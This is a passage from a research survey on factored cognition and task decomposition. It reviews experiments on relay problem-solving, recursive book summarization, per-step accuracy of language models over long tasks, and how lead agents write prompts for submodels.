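In the same period, Ought had people work on problems in relay. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes, then left their notes and code for the next person. In 48 hours of work, they started 40 puzzles and solved 4. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, though Goldhaber and Evans note that the players were new to relay work and might have improved with practice.

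The longest chain had 41 players. A mistake in one line of code was still there after the last player's turn, probably because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the program and find the error. Each player was like an answerer whose subquestion contains an earlier wrong answer. One participant recalled that the work went best when the previous player had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, and worst when there were ten pages of notes to read.

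By 2019, Ought had switched from producing answers to checking them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge chooses between two answers to a question about an album review, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert. The judge can read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. The experts give rival answers to each of these too, and a new judge chooses between them in the same way. Ought had not yet shown that this worked reliably. One tree grew to 42 subquestions, involved 22 people, and was still unfinished after two months.

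Ought (2020) published results for complete trees in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Judges then estimated how likely a single step was to hold, without seeing the other steps. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

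| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims with quotations, and the claim with its subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are probably too high. Ought chose the pass mark and the method of combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row. Three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, and calling every claim false would have scored about 51%. Ought says the results don't show a real difference between the last two rows, so the gain may have come from the quotations rather than the extra splitting.

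Ought came close to measuring accuracy on the subquestions when it collected 1,552 judgments on the 207 steps of the larger trees and plotted them against the experts' own estimates. However, it published no accuracy figure for the steps. The judges disagreed widely with one another. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

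One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Other parts of the review make it clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but no short quotation could establish this. A judge who rated the claim as likely true had weighed the quotations sensibly but was still wrong about the review. An accuracy figure for the judging step would therefore depend on whether the correct answer is defined as the one that best fits the quotations or the one that fits the whole review.

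### Summarizing a book from its own summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used versions of GPT-3 as the workers. A fixed program cut a book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, then groups of the resulting summaries, until a single summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. A person needed more than 13 hours to read and summarize a whole book, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks took.

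Every task in the tree has the same form, but the model reads the book's original text at the lowest level and model-written summaries at every level above it. During training, an earlier model wrote those summaries. When the newly trained model processes a whole book, it has to summarize its own summaries, which differ from the ones it trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, and say it is more severe later in a book and especially higher in the tree.

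They did not systematically measure how severe the shift was, and report only that further training on the lowest level generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. This suggests that the benefit of better input outweighed any harm from unfamiliar input, but the harm could still have been large. They could have isolated the harm by giving the same model two sets of equally good summaries, one from the earlier model and one of its own, and comparing the results.

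The researchers did collect ratings for the subtasks, on a scale from 1 to 7, but they told raters to compare each summary only with the text the model had been given. A summary that faithfully condensed a mistaken summary could therefore score well. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a character is asked for her hand, and the wider chapter shows that the request is for a dance. The model saw only a short passage and described the request as a marriage proposal. Every later summary built from that one could repeat the mistake without getting a lower rating.

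For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the models' summaries. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 slightly more than 5% of the time, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than for any individual subtask. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating through the tree. Because the subtask ratings ignored inherited errors, they can't be used to work out how much of the drop came from those errors, from missing context or from the shift.

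Some of the evidence is more encouraging. A model trained with reinforcement learning on only the opening passages of each book and a single summary of summaries did about as well on whole books as a model trained on the full tree. It coped with the later chapters and higher levels left out of its reinforcement learning. But the comparison is weak, because the final full-tree model was worse than the version before it and Wu and colleagues couldn't explain why. One possible reason is that raters agreed less when the input summaries were less coherent, so their feedback was less reliable higher in the tree.

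Wu and colleagues also tried a small fix for missing context, which was to show the model the question at every step of the tree. They took 100 questions about books and films and checked whether the final summary of each text contained the answer. Ordinary summaries fully answered 10 of the questions, while summaries written with the question in view answered 29. This method required summarizing the whole text again for each question.

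### Finding the step that fails

In the book experiment, a program did the splitting. EleutherAI, an open research group, had GPT-3 do the splitting as well. The task was to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions, so that finding g(5) might require f(3) and f(7). GPT-3 listed the values needed in one call, worked them out in further calls, and combined them in another. With one level of nesting, it was right 22.0% of the time this way, compared with 2.8% when it answered directly. With two levels the figures were 5.7% and 0.6%, and with three they were 0.9% and zero.

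The scores cover only final answers, so they don't show whether GPT-3 requested the wrong values or miscalculated the right ones. EleutherAI's published sample prompt also contains errors, such as 4 × 8 = 35, which may have lowered the scores. In a related test, GPT-3 worked through nested sums within a single response, and the share of wrong steps rose from 34% to 80% as the nesting deepened. The share of wrong final answers was similar, at 34% and 83%, so some of the wrong steps may only have repeated an earlier mistake.

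In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe a method for finding and fixing the faulty steps in a decomposition. They worked at Ought on Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple decomposition, runs it on papers with known answers, inspects the record of every model call to find the faulty step, changes it and repeats.

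In the existing system, a small model picked one paragraph as the most relevant, and a larger model, text-davinci-002, answered from that paragraph alone. In one test, the system had to report how well participants in each arm of a medical trial (a group that receives the same treatment) had followed their treatment. It was right for 53% of the 135 arms. Most of its errors, 51 in all, were replies that the paper didn't mention the matter when it did. In all 51, the small model had picked a paragraph without the answer, so "not mentioned" was the correct reply given only that paragraph.

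When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs themselves, accuracy rose to 77%. Only the paragraphs given to the answering model changed. A developer who had validated the answering step on well-chosen paragraphs would have expected 77% from the finished system and got 53%. This is the clearest measurement in these experiments of an error rate that did not carry over to the finished system.

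The overall score also hid the poor performance of the first step, which found just 9% of the relevant paragraphs. Papers gave the information for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have been right 59% of the time, more often than the real system.

To find more of the relevant paragraphs, Reppert and colleagues showed text-davinci-002 each paragraph with the question and measured how likely the model was to reply that the answer wasn't mentioned. They kept the paragraphs for which this reply was least likely. The share of relevant paragraphs found rose from 9% to 76%, but accuracy on the whole task rose only to 61%. A growing share of the remaining errors came from the answering step, which often left out numbers the experts wanted. Adding examples of good answers to the prompt raised accuracy to 70%.

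| Version | Naming the experiments | Naming the trial arms | Following treatment | Questions on language-technology papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 40% | 55% | 53% | 38% |
| Better choice of paragraphs | 55% | 78% | 61% | 55% |
| Better choice of paragraphs and example answers | 70% | 86% | 70% | 69% |

Another attempted fix was to restore missing context by having a model add explanations in square brackets to each paragraph, such as what a pronoun referred to. When combined with the better choice of paragraphs, this raised accuracy on naming experiments from 55% to 65%. But it lowered accuracy on trial arms from 78% to 75%, and on following treatment from 61% to 54%. Most paragraphs about following treatment already made sense alone, and the additions only made the model more likely to err.

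A third task was to describe the placebo used in a trial. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, but the test had only 20 trials. On the easier question of whether there was a placebo at all, accuracy rose from 71% to 98% over 48 trials, but a simple keyword search scored 94%. The results for the treatment question are more reliable, although they amount to fewer than 135 independent tests because several answers often came from the same paper.

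### What separate contexts cost and protect

Elicit's answering step was useful only when it could see a paragraph of the paper. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured, among other things, how much worse a model does when it sees only the subquestion. They gave a model related to Claude 1.3 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets and compared three ways of reasoning. The model wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote and answered subquestions in one continuous text, or wrote subquestions that fresh copies of the model answered without seeing the original question. In the last method, which they call factored decomposition, the model could put earlier answers into later subquestions.

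These experiments mainly tested faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects what led to the answer. In one test, researchers inserted a mistake into a step, let the model redo the later steps and checked whether the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this suggestion in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy indicated that the reasoning had left out something that affected the answer.

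| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion, in percentage points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions barely reduced accuracy. Answering them in separate contexts lowered it by about 4 points, but it stayed above the 79.7% the model achieved with worked examples and no written reasoning. Part of the loss probably came from missing context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and that the model sometimes repeated an unanswerable subquestion instead of correcting it. They did not report how often the subanswers were right.

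The separate contexts also helped, because a copy that sees only "When was this band formed?" can't be swayed by the answer the user hopes for. This is a modest version of what Christiano wanted from security amplification. The protection was incomplete because the copy that combined the subanswers still saw the user's suggestion.

The missing figure for subanswers matters more when the model's reasoning is more faithful. An inserted mistake changed about one answer in ten with a chain of thought, perhaps because the model partly ignored its own reasoning, and one in three with separate contexts. A system that relies on its subanswers is easier to check, but it is also more likely to give wrong final answers if a shift makes those subanswers less accurate.

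The models in all these experiments are several generations old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current systems would perform. Newer experiments use much stronger models but often leave the same gap. Bosse and colleagues, who studied forecasting questions, and Zhang and colleagues, who studied a scaffold for long documents, scored only the whole system.

### Splitting claims to check them

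Fact-checking systems often divide a text into small claims, check each one and combine the verdicts. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025) found that this sometimes lowers accuracy.

A calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose a checker judges each small claim correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it accepts a statement only if all five of its parts pass. It will accept a true statement 77% of the time and reject a statement with one false part 96% of the time. A checker that judges whole statements and is right 90% of the time will be more accurate on a test set unless more than about 68% of the statements are false, assuming each false statement has one false part. A developer could therefore find that splitting helps or hurts depending on the test set.

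Ought's trees of claims about film reviews had the same lopsided pattern. Only one of the 25 false claims got through, but 14 of the 24 true ones failed.

Splitting a claim can also remove context that its parts need. "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, the second in 1911" might become "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" and "The second was in 1911". A checker that searches for evidence on the second piece may find a document about a different event.

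### When the decomposer is out of its depth

Decomposers also adapt to the distribution of questions they train on. In 2019, participants in Ought's album-review game developed ways of splitting questions that were closely fitted to album reviews and the rules of the game. Ought wanted strategies that would also work elsewhere, and decided that its own staff would have to design them.

In the same year, Ought trained GPT-2 to split questions. For "How many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog?", the human-written example was to find the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide the first by the second. On similar questions it hadn't trained on, the model's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time. That may understate its ability because a question can have several good splits, but Ought also found that GPT-2 could learn the task only from highly structured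 examples.

Han and Gardent (2025) found that trained decomposers fail when applied to a new domain. Reppert and colleagues had more success with a decomposition designed by people. When they applied the procedure they had developed on medical trials to papers on language technology, accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. The part that transferred was a very general plan to find the relevant paragraphs and then answer from them. The example answers in the prompt came from the new field, and without them accuracy was 55%.

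A failing decomposer can make even careful validation of the answerer unreliable. For example, a developer might test the answerer on subquestions about transit systems. If users then ask about hospitals, the decomposer may write vaguer subquestions than any in the test.

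## How accurate are models on the single steps of a longer problem?

Most factored cognition experiments scored only final answers. Other researchers have graded the individual steps, usually on tasks where a program can compute the right answer to every step. Two early findings seemed to contradict each other, because some systems answered two-step questions correctly but got the parts wrong, while others answered the parts correctly but couldn't combine them.

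### Right parts and wrong wholes

*Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) tested three systems on 1,000 two-part questions, and also asked each part separately. The systems were given Wikipedia passages that contained the answers. One question asked in what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film that starred Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. Its two parts are which film this was (*End of Days*) and when the band promoted it (1999). One system correctly answered 1999 but named the wrong film, *True Lies*.

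| System | Whole question right | Of these, at least one part wrong | Both parts right | Of these, whole question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 58.1% | 60.4% | 27.9% | 17.6% |
| DecompRC | 63.1% | 50.4% | 34.3% | 8.7% |
| CogQA | 53.2% | 49.8% | 30.3% | 11.9% |

The scoring was so strict that "1986 to 2013" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "from 1986 to 2013". When Tang and colleagues accepted close matches, models still got at least one subquestion wrong in 38% to 49% of the questions they answered correctly. They noticed that the wording of the second subquestion often resembled the text around the answer, so a system could find "1999" near "Guns N' Roses" without knowing which film the question meant.

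The last column shows what researchers now call the compositionality gap, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong as a whole out of those whose parts it answers correctly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues (2023) with defining it. The gap is compatible with what Tang and colleagues found because the two results describe different groups of questions. Shortcuts let a system answer the whole question without the parts, while failures to combine facts make it miss the whole even when it can answer the parts. All three systems in the table did both.

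In the table, DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly, but it answered both parts correctly for only 27.9%. A scaffold that needed both subanswers would have made it much less accurate, and someone who knew only its score on whole questions could not have predicted this.

Many language models have a larger gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured it on four tasks with 100 examples each. The gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. It did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, had smaller gaps. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, compared with 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. DeepSeek's gap was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. On multilingual two-step questions, *Do Language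 Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed to combine correct subanswers in up to 18% of cases.

Small models still often fail to combine facts that they can give separately. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B gave nearly every fact in 20 two-step chains correctly, but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. They often stopped at the intermediate answer, for instance giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

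Studies of what happens inside models suggest a cause. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes evidence that a model's lower layers find the intermediate answer and its upper layers use it to look up the final one. Larger models are better at the first look-up but hardly better at the second. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the upper layers often fail to use the intermediate answer even when the lower layers have found it.

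The second look-up can be seen as a subquestion in an unusual form. During training, a model mostly meets Denmark as a word in a text, but in the question about Hamlet, Denmark exists only as an internal state partway through the network. When the model writes the word down, decomposition seems to turn this unfamiliar second step into an ordinary question about Denmark, which is probably one reason reasoning models have a smaller gap.

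It is less clear how much it helps to put the facts in the prompt. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites research in which models that couldn't combine memorized facts could combine facts given in the prompt. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens and gave them seven short sentences. These stated three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked a question that required following one of those links. None of the models reliably beat random guessing, which would be right a third of the time.

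### Accuracy over a long run

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the number of steps it can complete with a probability s of making no mistake is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If accuracy per step stays constant, a model with 99% accuracy has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation to argue that small gains in step accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. They then test whether step accuracy stays constant.

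The task was to keep a running total. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. Every turn named one word, and the model added its number to the total. This required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

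Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so inherited mistakes alone don't explain the drop. The models may have been confused by the growing length of the text or by their own earlier errors in it.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They attributed any drop from first-turn accuracy with an error-free history to the length of the text, and any further drop as the share of errors rose to the errors themselves. The models showed both effects. The researchers call the second one self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own. They suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely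 continuations, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

Larger models handled long text better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not have this problem, and their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. Their earlier reasoning was also removed from the history, and they did not refer to previous answers in their new reasoning. Deleting the history helped the non-thinking models too, but asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

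Self-conditioning, in which each mistake makes later ones more likely, can't cause the first error in a run, so it matters mainly for systems that can tolerate or repair some errors.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than about six. Among the thinking models, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

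Text can also reduce accuracy even when it contains no errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to write the record's number in the sequence, copy a code and a random token, and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag the duplicate instead.

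In 20 runs, the model never miscounted the records. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20. In a repeat on a second machine, 63% of lines had the wrong count but fewer than 1% had a wrong code or sum, so a developer who tested only the codes and sums would have missed the counting errors.

Even relevant text could make the count fail. Listing the codes seen so far reduced errors in spotting duplicates, but the count again failed in all 20 runs. A reminder of the correct count before each record worked much better. In shorter runs of 200 records with irrelevant text, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length didn't help. However, the reminder used the true count, which a real system would need to get from a trusted source.

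### A million steps in isolation

A scaffold can avoid both long histories and self-conditioning by giving each step a fresh context. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Models that write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

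The MAKER system gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without long reasoning. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

Isolation alone would not have been enough, because an error rate of 0.1% would still produce about a thousand wrong moves. MAKER therefore sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

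1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>),

where k is the required lead. With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes.

MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. This filter reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

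To estimate the error rate beforehand, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 random moves from the puzzle itself, so the test questions came from the same distribution as the real ones. They ran the sample twice, and the model got no move wrong both times, which suggested that errors were nearly independent. But in the full run, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers they reproduce, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The sample covered less than 1% of all moves, so it was unlikely to include this one.

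The right answer eventually won the vote, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that one step with an unusually high error rate could ruin a long run. They also supplied the strategy, so the test did not show whether a model can decide how to split a task. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split multiplication problems and voted on them. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

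### Hard steps

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this approach on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. It has n red and n blue checkers on a row of 2n + 1 squares, and the aim is to swap the two colors by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves, so even n = 17 needs only 323. As in the Hanoi test, each prompt included the strategy.

In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had an error rate near zero, but a few had error rates above 50%, for o4-mini at n = 12 and above and for GPT-5.2 at n = 15. On such a move, the model tends to repeat one wrong answer, so voting makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

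An average error rate can hide a few hard steps. Suppose a puzzle takes 195 moves to solve, and a model has an error rate of 0.1% on 193 of them and 60% on the other two. The average is 0.7%. If every move had that error rate, sampling answers for each move until one led by three votes would solve the puzzle more than 99.9% of the time. With the two hard moves, this voting method succeeds only 5% of the time if the wrong votes agree, compared with 13% for a single attempt without voting.

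Pushkin and Abbé developed a method called LEAD to get past hard moves. It first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they disagree, it prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. It discards sequences that contradict the moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

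| Model | n | Moves | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
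| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

GPT-5.2's results with voting show how a small shift in problem size can make test results misleading. The model almost always succeeded at n = 14 and n = 16 but never at n = 15. A developer who had tested only even sizes would reasonably have expected it to succeed at n = 15.

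Some moves seem to be hard because of how the puzzle is written down. The model has to write out the board after each move as a row of Rs and Bs, and it sometimes miscounts a long block of identical letters. On its hardest moves, o4-mini usually dropped an R, while GPT-5.2 usually added an extra B. The Hanoi disks are individually numbered, so they don't cause this problem. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers but didn't try it. Splitting each step into choosing a move and updating the board probably wouldn't help o4-mini, because its accuracy on the update alone was nearly as low as on the full step.

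Which moves were hard also depended on the model. At n = 13, error patterns differed far more between models than between repeated samples from the same model. Using several models might therefore help here, although accurate models often make the same mistakes on factual questions.

LEAD works partly because a move that is hard on its own can be easy as part of a sequence. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. A history of correct moves evidently helped the model, just as a history of errors hurts the models in the running-total task. Giving every step a fresh context removes both the help and the harm.

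In LEAD's tests of GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen3 at n = 16, the first votes agreed on wrong answers so often that the researchers raised the number of first votes to 70. With GPT-5.2, LEAD then used about 21 times as many tokens as ordinary voting. The voting method in the table lacked MAKER's filter for long or badly formatted answers, and Pushkin and Abbé say it is unclear whether that filter would catch such consistent errors.

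Averages can also mislead in more realistic tasks. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts grade 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The runs involved searching for information, using software tools and serving customers. Depending on the task set, 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, compared with 32% to 65% in failed ones. A step that relied on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong, so these aren't independent error rates.

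The weakest model, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before reaching the steps where it might have made more mistakes. High step accuracy can thus mean that a model was good at the steps or that it avoided the hard ones.

### Chains of thought on unfamiliar data

In a chain of thought, the model writes its own steps, so the training data affects both how it splits a problem and how it answers the parts. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch to control their training data exactly. The models learned to apply two operations to strings of letters. The first moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, which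 turns NCCYR into CCYRN.

The full chain of thought was right 100% of the time on combinations of operations from the training data, but only 0.01% of the time on new combinations of the same operations. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and models trained on one number of steps failed on problems with a different number.

Models sometimes scored very differently on the steps of a problem and on its final answer. When a new combination of operations applied the same one twice, the intermediate steps were always right but the final answers almost never were. When a model had learned two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other, all the steps were wrong but all the answers were right. The order of these operations doesn't affect the result, so the model could follow the order it had learned and still reach the right answer.

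Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from training and is unreliable outside them. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Goedecke objects that results from a model with about 600,000 parameters are weak evidence about large ones. The task also involves following a fixed procedure, whereas real reasoning models try an approach, notice that it isn't working and switch to another. Goedecke adds that people also reason badly outside their own fields, and that the study did not compare the model with them.

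Zhao and colleagues report similar trends after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of data, which partly answers the point about model size. But these models still did not need to change course partway through a problem. Zhao and colleagues accept that in ordinary language the effect may be subtler and depend more on the task.

Their own results also show that the problem can be easy to fix. The models quickly learned the new combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives another reason for optimism. A model trained by reinforcement learning on problems of at most four steps also learned to solve longer ones, in tests of up to eleven steps. The theory behind this result requires training to include enough simple examples, which training in amplification does.

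### Newer models

Some of these weaknesses may have shrunk since the experiments, but more recent models still do worse on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated 3D worlds in which each event has to cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 stages as it did on short sequences, and Fable 5.1 had a similar drop in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. Scores would fall with length even if the error rate per stage were constant, so these results don't show whether the later stages were harder for the models.

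*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) studies single decisions about how to proceed in a long task. Models made most of their errors on decisions whose consequences would appear only after much more work. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna wrote their longest reasoning on these decisions, but raising their reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed overall accuracy by only −0.2 and +2.2 percentage points, respectively. More reasoning can prevent mistakes in adding up a list, but it can't replace evidence that only later work will produce.

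## How do agent systems change the tasks their submodels receive?

In the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping tests, researchers wrote the prompt for every step, and it always contained the rules, the strategy and the current position. In most agent systems, a lead model instead writes the prompts for its submodels, the models that do the delegated work. A submodel receives only the information about the top-level question that the lead model includes, so its accuracy also depends on how well the lead model writes the prompt.

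### What a submodel no longer sees

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold whose lead model can only delegate a task or finish with an answer. To delegate, it chooses an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model. The submodel sees only the instruction and the context. It works for up to 50 steps, and then another model summarizes the record. The lead model receives the summary, along with any useful files and error messages, and can delegate again, up to ten times in all.

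Information can go missing in both directions. An example from Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, shows how it can happen on the way down. A programming problem calls an unbroken stretch of a list "complete" if it contains as many different values as the whole list, and asks how many complete stretches there are. For the list 1, 3, 1, 2, 2, the answer is 4. The Conductor, a small model that plans work for larger ones, wrote a plan with two steps:

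1. Ask one worker to "develop an efficient algorithm to count the number of complete subarrays of an array". Show it no earlier answers.
2. Ask a second worker to implement that algorithm in Python. Show it the first subtask and the first worker's answer.

In Nielsen and colleagues' format, a worker receives its subtask and any earlier subtasks and answers that the Conductor shares. Neither subtask here defines "complete". A worker without other information would have to guess the meaning, and might guess correctly if it had seen the puzzle in training. If it guessed wrong, the second worker would receive an algorithm for a different problem. Even if the second worker implemented that algorithm perfectly in Python, the program would return wrong counts. Ordinary programming tests wouldn't predict this failure, because they include the whole problem.

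A submodel's summary can leave out a guess about what the task meant. If the submodel identified two possible meanings of "complete" and picked one, but returned only the resulting algorithm in its summary, the lead model would have no indication of a problem.

Some newer systems give submodels other ways to find missing context. *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding tool that lets a lead agent delegate to teammates, which work in parallel and coordinate with one another. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) scaled this approach to one lead agent and 999 helpers, which wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

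The developers gave the team 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from an earlier run. They told the lead to split up the work and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Helpers could also consult a shared database, where agents claimed tasks and left notes, and a shared repository of proofs and plans.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the earlier run took 11 days and produced 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin and colleagues write that the run's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Moving to a platform that linked every statement to its smaller parts solved the problem.

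In mathematics, the proof language Lean rejects invalid proofs, a check that most delegated work lacks. A helper that misunderstands its task will therefore usually waste time without passing a false result to the others. For the same reason, the finished proof doesn't show how often helpers misunderstood their tasks.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a well-defined prompt and a well-defined result, but currently do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Using agents as tools works only if the prompt is well defined.

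### How well models write instructions for other models

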